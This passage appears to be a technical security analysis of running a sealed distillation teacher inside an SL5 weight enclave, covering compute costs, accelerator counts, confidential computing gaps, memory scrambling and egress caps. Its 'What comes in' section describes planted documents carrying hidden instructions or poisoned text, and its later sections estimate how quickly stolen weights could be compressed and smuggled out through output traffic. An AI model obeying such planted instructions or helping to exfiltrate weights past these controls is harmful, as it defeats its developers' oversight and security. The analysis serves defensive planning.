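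The estimate for the text job is probably too low, because it counts only the tokens the teacher writes. In NVIDIA's translation work, the model also read about 0.6 tokens of English for each token in the finished collection, for the twelve main Indian languages in their native scripts. The same model then read each translation again next to its source and scored it, which added another 1.6 tokens. If the sealed teacher worked this way, it would process about 3.2 tokens for every token of finished text, and the text job would grow to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That leaves out the translations that failed the check and had to be rewritten. A developer could roughly halve the teacher's processing by having another model do the checking.

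Records of real jobs fit the rule fairly well. Niklaus and colleagues compared how many tokens several projects produced per GPU-hour on the same type of chip. REWIRE produced about 1.1 million with a 70-billion-parameter model, and FinePhrase produced about 33 million with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The rule predicts a 41-fold difference, and the actual difference was 30-fold. The projects also used different prompts and software, so the match is only approximate.

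Live scoring is awkward, but it takes relatively little computation. Each of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training steps used at most 197 million tokens. A hundred steps of that size would require about 8 × 10²¹ operations from the example teacher, five times as many as the small job and about a fiftieth as many as the text job.

### When does distillation pay?

If labelling takes more than three times as much computation as training the student, the developer might do better to skip the teacher and train the student for longer. Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, designed their experiments around this trade-off. They trained teachers and students on English web text, and the students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. In one set of runs, six teachers each taught students of many sizes, with the computation for the students held at fixed levels. In another,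 the teachers' size and training data varied while the students stayed the same. A third set paired ten teachers with students of five sizes, each trained on several amounts of data.

They fitted a formula to the results that predicts the student's final loss, $L_S$, on ordinary text:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}} \left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1} \left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

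$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached without a teacher, $N_S$ is the student's size and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it learns from. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or sees more text, so a student with unlimited capacity and data would match its teacher's loss. The middle factors grow as the teacher improves, and past some point they add more to the student's loss than the better teacher takes away, which is how the formula reproduces the capacity gap. The predictions came within about 1% of the measured losses.

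In the formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a large teacher partway through training should teach about as well as a smaller, fully trained one with the same loss.

For the cost, Busbridge and colleagues write an equation with two switches. Using the rule of 2 operations per parameter, it becomes

$$C \approx 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T \left(\delta_{\text{label}} D_S + 3\, \delta_{\text{train}} D_T\right)$$

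where $D_T$ is the number of tokens the teacher trained on. Setting $\delta_{\text{label}}$ to 1 charges the teacher's labelling to the student, and setting $\delta_{\text{train}}$ to 1 charges the teacher's own training to it. Which switches to turn on depends on the developer's situation. A developer who has a teacher for other reasons can leave out its training, and one who has already stored the labels can leave out the labelling too. The last column below shows how many tokens the example student could train on without a teacher for the same computation.

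| What the developer counts | Operations | Ordinary training for the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 trillion tokens |
| Student's training and labelling | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 65 trillion tokens |
| Student's and teacher's training | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 315 trillion tokens |
| All three | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 365 trillion tokens |

In these experiments, distillation never beat ordinary training when the total computation included training the teacher. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher is therefore better off training the small model directly. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation gives better results up to a certain amount of computation or data, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up and can overtake it.

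A sealed teacher satisfies the first condition if the developer built it mainly for its own research. Nobody would build it just to teach the example student. When Busbridge and colleagues counted all the computation and searched for the best way to use it, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student. For large students and large amounts of computation, the total was split about equally among training the teacher, labelling and training the student. For the example models, 82% of the computation would go to training the teacher.

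The second condition is harder to check. It requires the example student to be on the right side of the threshold at 15 trillion tokens, and no one has measured the threshold for a model that large. But training on 65 trillion tokens instead would require that many good tokens to exist. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) argues that the supply of high-quality human text can no longer keep up with the computing power available for training. If so, the developer can't get past the threshold by adding more web pages, and using a teacher's probabilities to get more out of each page looks more worthwhile than the comparison of operations alone suggests.

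### Ways to reduce the teacher's work

The simplest way to reduce the teacher's computation per student is to reuse its outputs. If three students train on the labelling job's output, the job's computation per student drops from 6 × 10²⁴ operations to 2 × 10²⁴, as long as all three use the teacher's vocabulary. Text written by the teacher can also be reused. NVIDIA found that Nemotron 3.5 Super kept improving over several passes through the same reasoning traces from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An earlier model had mostly stopped improving after one pass through DeepSeek-V4-Pro's traces. NVIDIA suspects that a small student needs more exposure to Kimi K3's denser reasoning. Each extra pass requires more computation to train the student, but none from the teacher.

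*Ministral 3* (2026) describes another way to share the labels. The French company Mistral started with a mid-sized model, removed some of its less important parts, and trained what remained on the original model's logits. It then repeated both steps, with the same teacher, to get a family of smaller models. Each stage continues through the training data from where the previous one stopped, so the whole family goes through the data only once.

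A student that starts from an existing model also needs fewer tokens. NVIDIA built both Nemotron 3.5 students on earlier models, which is why a trillion tokens was enough for each. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA project, used 380 billion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train from scratch. If the example student needed only a trillion tokens, the labelling job would fall to 4 × 10²³ operations, the same as the text job.

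The 2024 project made its students by cutting down the teacher itself. A student made this way from a sealed teacher would carry some of the protected weights out of the enclave, so the developer would have to start from a less sensitive model. The project also found it crucial to fine-tune the teacher on the new data first if the teacher hadn't seen it. A sealed teacher would have to be fine-tuned inside the enclave, and this training takes 6 operations per parameter instead of 2.

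A developer that plans ahead can avoid most of the labelling, because training the teacher already includes a forward pass that produces probabilities for every token in its training data. Meta did this with Behemoth, whose training supplied the targets for most of Maverick's data. The same approach could bring the extra computation for the labelling job close to zero. The developer would only have to save the probabilities, and send them out of the enclave if the student trains elsewhere.

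The drawback is that early targets come from a half-trained model. The formula from Busbridge and colleagues suggests that this affects the student only through the teacher's loss at the time, so probabilities from the second half of training should be nearly as good as those from the finished model. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tested small students with teachers trained far less than usual, and found gains on some measures and small losses on others. A developer could also save only the probabilities from the last 15 trillion of the teacher's 30 trillion tokens. But the developer has to choose the student's data before the teacher's training ends, and any data added later needs a new forward pass through the teacher, as happened at Meta.

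For simple judgements, the teacher can label a small sample and leave the rest to a smaller model. Hugging Face did this for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model, rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier learned to predict the ratings and then scored the remaining pages. Niklaus and colleagues used the same classifier to separate good pages from bad in their experiments. If the example teacher rated 500,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, an eighth of the small job. Reading all 15 trillion tokens would take 30,000 times as much. This method works because the classifier only has to learn one fairly easy distinction. The classifier can't replace the teacher's probabilities, since a model that could reproduce those would already be as good as the teacher.

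### What would add to it

Long agent transcripts could turn the small job into a large one. An agent is a model that works through a task in many turns by running programs, opening files or searching the web, and a transcript records everything it did and saw. These transcripts are getting long. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on software-engineering data, including agent transcripts, in stretches of 256,000 tokens, and later fine-tuned it on examples packed into sequences of up to 524,288 tokens. If the small job consisted of 800,000 transcripts of 250,000 tokens each, it would total 200 billion tokens, 50 times as many as before.

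Each token would also take more computation. The rule of 2 operations per parameter leaves out attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it, so attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. If the example teacher, with its hidden states of 16,000 numbers, has 100 layers and every layer uses all the earlier tokens, attention takes about 4 × 100 × 16,000 = 6.4 million operations for each earlier token. In a transcript of 250,000 tokens, the average token has 125,000 before it, which adds 8 × 10¹¹ operations to the 4 × 10¹¹ that the parameters require. This triples the computation per token and brings the job to 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which is 150 times as many as the original small job and more than half as many as the text job.

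New designs reduce this added computation. In Trinity Large, three of every four layers attend only to the nearest 4,096 tokens. The same arrangement in the example teacher would cut the added computation from 200% to about 55%. The teacher also doesn't write much of the transcript, which includes file contents and program output. But the saving depends on keeping the results of earlier turns in memory. If a teacher had to reread the transcript from the beginning at each of 100 equal turns, it would process about 50 times as many tokens.

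A shortage of human text would also encourage developers to generate more pre-training text each year. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* introduces a method for generating new training text from existing documents, and reports that it gives a student the equivalent of 5.2 times as much unique data as simple repetition does. Gains like that give developers good reason to generate more text, although small models may do much of the generating.

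How often the developer repeats a job may matter more than the size of any one job. NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V4-Pro's solutions for its June 2026 model, and by October it had Kimi K3 solve the same maths and science problems. Repeating this small job every few months would take very little computation for the owner of a sealed teacher. But three full labelling jobs, each on new data, would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, half as many as training the teacher took.

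## How many machines must hold the weights, and what can an attacker reach on them?

The number of machines that hold the teacher's weights depends mostly on how fast each job has to run. To finish each job within 90 days, the example teacher must write about 510 tokens a second for the small job and 129,000 for the text job, and read 1.9 million a second for the labelling job.

### Machines for each job

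Large models run on specialised chips called accelerators, which have their own fast memory. Suppose one accelerator running the example teacher can generate 1,000 tokens a second, or process 4,000 input tokens a second. The text job then needs about 130 accelerators and the labelling job about 480. The small job needs only half the speed of one accelerator, but the teacher is far too big to fit in one accelerator's memory.

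Published benchmarks provide a check on these assumed rates. MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes an "offline" test in which the system receives all the questions at once and has no time limit on any one answer. A sealed teacher runs under similar conditions. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists a September 2026 result in which 288 GB300 accelerators ran DeepSeek-R1 at 2.7 million tokens a second, or about 9,400 per accelerator. DeepSeek-R1 has about 37 billion active parameters, and the example teacher has 200 billion. If speed is inversely proportional to active parameters, the teacher would write about 1,740 tokens a second on each accelerator.

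Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, gives a much lower estimate. It uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and NVIDIA reported in April 2026 that it ran at 271 tokens a second per GB300. Adjusted to 200 billion active parameters, that is about 550 tokens a second. The Llama test uses collections of long documents, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. The score counts only the tokens the model writes, so it leaves out a lot of work the accelerators did to read those documents.

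The table applies the same adjustment to several results. The H200 figure and the first GB300 figure come from NVIDIA's September 2025 results, and MLCommons did not verify the H200 figure. Vera Rubin is NVIDIA's newest accelerator, and its result is a preview.

| Accelerator and model tested | Date | Tokens per second, each | Adjusted to the example teacher | Accelerators for the text job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
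| H200, DeepSeek-R1 | September 2025 | 1,253 | 232 | 555 |
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1 | September 2025 | 5,842 | 1,081 | 119 |
| GB300, Llama 3.1 405B | April 2026 | 271 | 549 | 234 |
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1 | September 2026 | 9,393 | 1,738 | 74 |
| Vera Rubin, DeepSeek-R1 | September 2026 | 16,435 | 3,040 | 42 |

The text job takes between 74 and 234 GB300 accelerators, and the assumed 130 is a reasonable middle value. The lower figure may be too low because the DeepSeek-R1 test requires only 99% of the 16-bit model's accuracy, so a company can enter a faster version with fewer bits per parameter than the example teacher's 8.

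Better software accounts for much of the improvement. Between September 2025 and April 2026, NVIDIA's offline rate for DeepSeek-R1 on the GB300 rose by 68%, to 9,821 tokens a second per accelerator. A weight enclave would probably get such improvements late, because all new code must pass testing and be signed before it can run there.

The labelling job is harder to check, because these tests measure writing speed. In the nearest comparable test, SemiAnalysis ran Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot AI model with about 32 billion active parameters, on requests with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. It reached a peak of 12,587 tokens a second per accelerator. If that total includes the tokens read, the example teacher would process about 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator, and the labelling job would need about 960 accelerators. Labelling should run faster than this because it involves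 no writing. The assumed 4,000 tokens a second per accelerator would require $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, about a third of the rated 8-bit speed of a current NVIDIA accelerator, which is plausible for this kind of work. A range of 480 to 960 accelerators seems fair.

### Why work without waiting users is efficient

To write one token, the example teacher's accelerators must fetch its 200 gigabytes of active weights from memory. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) gives the memory speed of a server with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators as 64 terabytes a second, so sixteen B200s could fetch the weights in about 1.6 milliseconds. Writing one text at a time, the teacher could produce at most 640 tokens a second, and the accelerators would spend nearly all of that time fetching weights instead of calculating.

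If the teacher writes 800 texts at once, their tokens need different parts of the network, so the accelerators have to fetch nearly all 2 terabytes of weights at each step. They also fetch the stored results for each text so far, which add 0.8 terabytes if those results take up 1 gigabyte per text. One step now takes about 22 milliseconds, 14 times as long as with a single text, but it yields 800 tokens instead of one. Total output rises 57-fold, to about 36,600 tokens a second, while each text grows at only 46 tokens a second.

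Real systems fall short of these limits, but measurements show the same trade-off. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis describes, raising each user's generation speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut total output per accelerator from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. At the slower speed, a 5,000-token solution takes 200 seconds, which doesn't matter for a sealed teacher as long as the whole job finishes on time.

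MLPerf's "interactive" test sets the sort of speed limits that customers do. The answer must start within 1.5 seconds and then take no more than 15 milliseconds per token. Under those limits, NVIDIA's rate for DeepSeek-R1 on the GB300 drops from 9,400 tokens a second per accelerator to about 3,600, so the text job would need about 190 accelerators instead of 74.

Labelling is efficient even with few documents in progress, because the accelerators can use each weight for thousands of tokens after fetching it once.

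### The small job still needs a full copy

The small job still needs the whole model in memory. The weights alone fill seven GB300s, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or twelve B200s, which have 180 gigabytes each. With room for the texts in progress, the developer would need about ten GB300s or sixteen B200s.

At the assumed rate, twelve accelerators generate 12,000 tokens a second and finish the small job in about four days. Running the job at full speed, then clearing the memory and keeping the weights encrypted for the other 86 days, is safer than spreading the job over all 90 days. Spreading it out would leave readable weights on nearly idle accelerators for three months.

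Accelerator-days, the number of accelerators multiplied by the days they run, roughly measure how much hardware holds the weights and for how long. At the assumed rates, the small job takes about 46 accelerator-days, the text job 11,600 and the labelling job 43,400. Assuming the same efficiency, training the teacher took about six times as many as the labelling job, so the developer has already had to protect far more hardware than teaching needs.

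The number of copies of the weights depends on how many accelerators share each copy. With twelve per copy, the text job's 130 accelerators would hold about 11 copies and the labelling job's 480 would hold 40. NVIDIA also sells racks of 72 closely linked accelerators. With one copy per rack, the text job would need two copies and the labelling job seven, and each accelerator would hold about 28 gigabytes of the weights instead of 167. Spreading each copy across more accelerators makes theft harder for someone who has tampered with a few chips, but not for someone who controls the software that loads the weights onto all of them.

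### Compared with public service and internal research

Serving the public with the teacher would take far more machines. Suppose a service gives each of 100 million people ten 500-token answers a day. That is 500 billion tokens a day, or 5.8 million a second on average, and two days of this traffic would equal the whole text job. At the interactive rate, adjusted to the example teacher, the service would need about 8,700 GB300s, more than 100 times the 74 that the text job needs. It would also need spare machines for busy hours.

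Serving a model to the public also changes where its weights are held. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a developer rents accelerators in another company's data centre. The developer controls the software but not the hardware, and other customers' machines may share the network. The same weights stay in memory through millions of requests. A sealed teacher does not run on another company's hardware or share a network with other customers, and its developer can choose when to load the weights.

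The comparison with internal research is closer. Suppose a laboratory close to automating its AI research, the main case that Thiergart and colleagues consider, runs 10,000 research agents continuously, each generating 50 tokens a second. Together they would generate 500,000 tokens a second, so the text job would increase the teacher's output by only about a quarter. With 1,000 agents, the text job would more than triple the teacher's output.

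If the teacher already does research inside the enclave, the small job needs no new machines, because it can run on those the research agents aren't using. The text job could partly run on them too. Most of the staff who operate and repair the machines are already there. Teaching still adds its own programs, large amounts of incoming text if the job labels or rewrites documents, and outputs that leave the facility instead of staying with the researchers. If the teacher does no research, teaching is the only reason to unlock the weights and accounts for all of the exposure.

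### From encrypted storage to accelerator memory

To start the teacher, the developer has to release the decryption keys and move the weights from storage into accelerator memory. The weights pass through a host, an ordinary computer that controls a group of accelerators. They stay in accelerator memory, unchanged, for as long as the teacher runs.

NVIDIA's recent accelerators offer confidential computing, which uses hardware to stop unauthorised software from accessing data in use. It encrypts traffic between the host and the accelerators, and among accelerators in the same protected group. But Jain and colleagues point out that it controls access to accelerator memory without encrypting what is stored there. The accelerators have to fetch weights for every token, and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Anyone who gets past the access controls can therefore read the weights.

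The networks between racks are another weakness. According to Jain and colleagues, confidential computing doesn't encrypt them, and the largest group of accelerators it can protect is one Vera Rubin rack of 72. This limit matters less for teaching than for training one huge model. The text job might fit on a single Vera Rubin rack if the preview result holds up. For the labelling job, each rack can hold a complete copy of the model and label its own share of the documents, so only documents and results have to travel between racks once the weights are loaded.

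Jain and colleagues also cite earlier demonstrations of two kinds of attack. In one, an observer on the link between host and accelerator reconstructed a neural network from the traffic. In the other, an attacker with altered driver software copied accelerator memory without interrupting the model. Many attackers on a shared cloud server would find it hard to get the access these attacks require. A private building removes the other tenants, but the SL5 attacker may still gain that access by recruiting an insider or tampering with a component before delivery.

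Repairs give such an insider regular opportunities. Assuming 10% of accelerators fail in a year, the text job would have about three failures in 90 days, the labelling job about twelve, and the small job probably none in its four days. Under the SL5 draft, outside technicians need a continuous escort, and the facility logs everything they do. Two people, at least one with the highest clearance, must approve operations on the weights themselves. These rules make a lone saboteur's work harder, but they help less if the replacement part already contains a hidden modification. The draft therefore also calls for inspections of critical hardware, by X-ray among other methods, before first use and at intervals afterwards.

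Running machines also give off radio signals and draw varying amounts of power, and both can reveal something about the computation. The draft requires shielding around the secure area and around the racks that run protected models, along with a conditioned power supply. It bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. It still leaves open how strong the rack shielding must be and whether an enclave needs its own building or just its own room or rack.

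### What the SL5 draft requires of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to stay safe even if an attacker takes over the host. In their design, the weights reach the accelerator encrypted, the accelerator alone decrypts them, and it encrypts any protected data again before the host can touch it. This requires hardware with the following features:

- A built-in identity and protected key storage, so that the accelerator can prove what it is and which firmware it runs before anyone sends it weights.
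- Memory isolation that the accelerator controls and the host can't override, even with full administrator rights.
- Encryption of everything that passes between accelerators.
- Protection against tampering at the compute cores and the memory, possibly including automatic erasure.
- A check that all code, from the firmware up to the programs that run the model, carries an approved signature.

Today's accelerators don't meet the full list. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the host's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could also undermine the accelerator's protection. Commercial suppliers also don't promise protection against physical attacks, which the SL5 attacker may well attempt.

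An attacker who controls the host might also run approved programs in an order that moves protected data out, even if each signed program is harmless by itself. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in two remedies. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks that tasks run in an approved sequence, without relying on the host's processor. The second is to allow only large, combined programs that the developer has verified as a whole. A developer could do this without a chip maker's help, but its software would become more complicated.

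A sealed teacher is easier to secure in this respect than a model that does research. Labelling repeats one operation on each document, and writing training text isn't much more varied. The developer could probably do both with a short list of programs that stay unchanged for months. Researchers often want to change their programs, and every change is another chance to approve something dangerous.

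Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that a developer has to influence the design while the chip maker is still working on the architecture. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Until they are, a developer with a sealed teacher would have to rely more on the building, the staff and the limit on outgoing data.

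### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM is a software defence that a developer could add to existing accelerators. Software for running models normally places the weights in long, ordered stretches of memory, so a thief with a raw copy of that memory can work out which piece belongs where. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pieces. It also fills unused capacity on the link to the host with dummy traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data over it.

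Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM by attacking their own machines. They copied the accelerator's memory and tried to reassemble the weights by testing different orders. This method rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but with CloakLM it failed within the same time, even on models as small as 64 megabytes. The dummy traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

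The defence slows the job very little. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown while the models ran. Scattering the weights took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator, and loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. If that rate held for the example teacher's 2 terabytes, loading would take an extra 37 minutes, which hardly matters in a job that lasts days or months.

The tests of CloakLM covered only models of 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, and they assumed a trustworthy host. An attacker who controls the host can look up where the pieces went. An eight-hour test is also weak evidence that CloakLM would withstand a state. The scrambled pieces are still the real weights, and once an attacker has copied them, specialists can spend years looking for a better method than trying one order after another. CloakLM is therefore better understood as a delay than as a substitute for encryption,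 and Jain and colleagues say that they aim to make theft harder, not impossible. They also say, without testing it, that an attacker with physical access could read the weights from memory even on hardware with confidential computing.

### What comes in

An attacker may also try to reach the machines through the data the teacher reads. The labelling job takes in 15 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, and the attacker could have written some of those pages. The problems the teacher solves and the documents it rewrites are also untrusted unless the developer produced them.

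A malicious document could exploit a flaw in the software that processes it. It could also contain instructions that the teacher follows as if the developer had given them, or text designed to teach the student something harmful. Thiergart and colleagues treat all such content as malicious code and warn that a successful attack could sabotage research or even lead to theft of the model.

The danger depends on what the teacher can do with the document. In the labelling job, the teacher only returns probabilities, so hidden instructions can do little, although poisoned text may still reach the student. In the text job, the teacher may obey the instructions and write something the developer doesn't want. A teacher that writes agent transcripts runs programs and opens files, so a successful instruction could do much more damage. When a protected model designs experiments, Thiergart and colleagues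 want them run in confined environments outside the weight enclave, where the programs can't touch the weights. The same separation would suit the programs a teacher runs while writing agent transcripts.

The draft's screening rules would be manageable for the small job but a burden for the labelling job. Automatic detectors check everything first, and people review what the detectors flag. If a page has 1,000 tokens, the labelling job covers 15 billion pages. Even if the detectors flag only one page in 10,000, people would have to review 1.5 million pages. At a minute each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. The same rate would flag only 80 of the 800,000 problems in the small job. Thiergart and colleagues allow reviewers to check a sample instead of everything, and a developer could also discard flagged pages, since a single web page is rarely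 worth a minute of review.

The draft also asks developers to record which version of the detectors checked each piece of data, so that they can check it again when the detectors improve. Rechecking is useful for text that hasn't reached the teacher yet, but it can't undo an attack that already has.

A public model is much easier to attack than a sealed teacher, because the attacker can choose every query, read the answer at once and try again, from thousands of accounts if necessary. To attack a sealed teacher, they have to plant a document without knowing whether the developer will collect it, whether it will pass screening, or how the teacher will respond. The first result they see may be the behaviour of a student released months later. A state can plant many documents and wait, but without quick feedback it would struggle to develop an attack that works on a model it has never been able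 to query. It could practise on released students and other public models, and some of what works on them may also work on the teacher.

A developer can reduce this risk further by writing the small job's problems itself or having staff check them all. It can also leave bulk rewriting to an ordinary model outside the enclave, which keeps those web pages away from the teacher.

### Can a developer protect weights in use from a top state?

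Some security practitioners think no set of measures can protect a file for two years while it is in use if stealing it is among a leading state's highest priorities. They argue that published lists of defences don't address many ordinary espionage techniques. They also doubt companies would accept the strictest demands, such as complete isolation and control over the supply chain. In their experience, organisations that ask for this level of protection refuse to pay for it, then adopt something weaker and treat it as equivalent. If they are right, the only reliable defence is not to create the model.

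Thiergart and colleagues are more hopeful, but they write only that SL5 could "plausibly thwart" such operations, without giving a probability or a length of time. They also admit that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and that a company's certification of its own buildings may not mean much.

The two sides therefore disagree more about whether a company would build and maintain the full design than about what a state can do. The draft gives some reason to think companies are interested. Its acknowledgements include the head of security at OpenAI, a deputy head of security at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that this doesn't mean they endorse the document. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. None of this commits a laboratory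 to accepting slower research and the cost of new buildings, so the sceptics' point about weaker substitutes still stands.

A sealed teacher may not need to run continuously for two years, so the sceptical view is less decisive for it. Suppose a facility has an 80% chance of protecting a model for two years, and the risk is the same every day. The chance of losing the weights would be about 2.7% over a 90-day job and 0.1% over the four days of the small job. If the sceptics are closer to the truth and the two-year chance of success is only 20%, those chances rise to 18% and 0.9%.

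The risk won't be the same every day. An attacker can spend years preparing and act when the developer loads the weights. A modified component may be in the building long before the job starts, and an insider will probably know the schedule. Four days of use could then be enough for the attacker, so inspecting the machines thoroughly before loading the weights would help the developer more than shortening the job by another day.

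## Can a limit on outgoing data still protect the weights?

An attacker who reaches the teacher's weights inside the enclave still has to get 2 terabytes out of the building. A cap on outgoing data can make that take years, but only if the teacher's legitimate outputs are much smaller than its weights, as they are in the small job. The text job sends out twice as much data as the weights contain, so the cap has to be combined with other defences. The labelling job sends out so much that a cap gives little protection.

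### The argument for a capped line

Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, that limiting outgoing data can protect model weights. Most secrets, such as emails or source code, are small enough to send in seconds, so no workable traffic limit would stop a spy from stealing them. Model weights are much larger, while the text a model writes is compact. If the only cable out of a building carries 10 gigabytes a day, sending out 2 terabytes of weights takes 200 days, even for a thief who controls every server inside.

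Counting bytes on a cable is also much simpler than securing the software on hundreds of machines. Greenblatt suggests a building with a single entrance and an outgoing cable that physically can't exceed the limit. Several independent devices would count the traffic, some built by different manufacturing processes in case one type has a hidden backdoor. Incoming data could use separate one-way cables, which would suit the labelling job because it has to take in about 60 terabytes of documents.

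The plan depends on how much text a model generates over its lifetime compared with its own size, a ratio Greenblatt called his main uncertainty. He expected it to be favourably low for a laboratory's best model, because a company that planned to generate vastly more tokens than it trained on would do better to spend more on training. He therefore guessed that lifetime output would be at most ten to a hundred times the training data, and possibly much less. He gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee that an attacker would have to defeat the building's physical security to take the weights. He gave about a 60% chance that limiting uploads and compressing outputs would be a useful defence even without a guarantee. He also wrote that he isn't a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

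Greenblatt's worked example shows how much the protection depends on compression. He imagined a future 100-terabyte model that writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens in total. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. But 0.1 bits was an optimistic guess. In a small experiment for the post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token but found little sign that 0.1 was achievable without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would be as large as the model. The example teacher is also 50 times smaller than Greenblatt's imagined model, which leaves less margin between the size of its output and the size of its weights.

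At least one developer, Anthropic, has adopted the idea. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "egress bandwidth controls" among the measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, says they are meant to help detect and prevent theft of the weights. Anthropic aimed these measures at attackers other than states. It said it expected the limits to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult even from badly compromised systems, which implies that they weren't yet that low. Anthropic also has a harder problem than the owner of a sealed teacher, because it serves the public. The public service imagined earlier, with 500 billion tokens a day, would send out about 2 terabytes of text daily, which is as large as the example teacher's full set of weights.

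### What each job sends

The SL5 draft's egress limit relies on the same argument. Its control against data theft, SC-7(10), ties the limit to the model's size. Thiergart and colleagues say this assumes that protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". They write that "alternative controls are required" where that is false, but they don't say which.

To test the assumption, suppose text takes 4 bytes per token. A label needs a token's number and its probability. This pair also takes about 4 bytes, so 256 pairs take about a kilobyte.

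| Job | Bytes per token | Total sent | Compared with the teacher | Average over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small job | 4 | 16 gigabytes | 0.8% | 0.18 gigabytes a day |
| Text job | 4 | 4 terabytes | 2 times | 44 gigabytes a day |
| Labelling job | About 1,000 | 15 petabytes | 7,500 times | 167 terabytes a day |

The assumption holds easily for the small job. It fails for the text job, even though the teacher writes only one token for every two parameters, because a token takes 4 bytes and a parameter takes 1. Sending token numbers instead of text would help a little. With a vocabulary of 260,000, each number needs 18 bits, which reduces the output to 2.25 terabytes, but this is still larger than the teacher's weights.

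A limit on outgoing data can't protect the weights during the labelling job, even if the developer records less at each position. A connection that can carry the full 15 petabytes of output in 90 days can carry the teacher in 17 minutes. Recording 32 tokens per position instead of 256 still leaves almost 2 petabytes, nearly 1,000 times the teacher's size. Even a single two-byte number per position adds up to 30 terabytes, which is still more than the teacher's size. These figures exclude the documents, since the developer already has them outside.

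The draft lets developers use encrypted disks, under physical guard, to move data that exceeds the cap, mainly between enclaves. The labels would fill 500 disks of 30 terabytes, each big enough for 15 copies of the teacher. If the developer sent these disks to a less protected building, it would be sending out storage large enough to hold the weights, which the cap is supposed to prevent.

Live scoring sends little data if the teacher returns only one number per token. A training step the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra's, at most 197 million tokens, would send about 0.4 gigabytes at two bytes per token, or 40 gigabytes for a hundred steps. With 256 probabilities per token, the hundred steps would send 20 terabytes. Whether the egress limit works therefore depends on whether the teacher returns a noisy one-number signal or a fuller one. A teacher that only marks answers right or wrong needs to send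 even less, just 100 kilobytes for 800,000 answers.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing more processing inside the enclave, for example by combining results or removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. The developer can't always remove a teacher's reasoning, since it may be what the student has to learn. But the developer can check solutions inside the enclave and send out only those worth keeping. If the teacher writes four solutions for each one kept, this cuts the outgoing data by three quarters.

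### How long would a theft take?

A thief can't normally use the whole cable. If random-looking data replaced the training text, the people training the student would notice, so the thief has to hide stolen data in output that still looks right. Greenblatt expected this to leave only a small part of the traffic usable. The time needed is

$$T = \frac{M}{R \times f}$$

where $M$ is the size of the stolen file, $R$ is the daily traffic and $f$ is the fraction of it that the thief can use. For the text job, $R$ is 44 gigabytes a day. If the thief can use a tenth, which is an assumption, 2 terabytes takes about 450 days. The job lasts 90, so the thief gets a fifth of the weights.

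*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that weights may compress far more than normal serving practice suggests. Its main result is a 16-fold reduction of a small model stored at 16 bits per parameter. The example teacher is already stored at 8 bits, so the equivalent reduction would be 8-fold, giving a 250-gigabyte file that would take 56 days to steal. If a much larger model could be compressed twice as much, the file would be 125 gigabytes and the theft would take 28 days. No one has shown this for a model of 2 trillion parameters, but a developer planning against a state should allow for it. In that case, the text job would last three times as long as the theft.

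The shorter time also gives the defender fewer chances to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance $p$ of detection each day, so a theft lasting $T$ days succeeds with probability $(1-p)^T$. If $p$ is 1%, a 28-day theft succeeds about 75% of the time, compared with about 1% for a 450-day theft spread over several text jobs.

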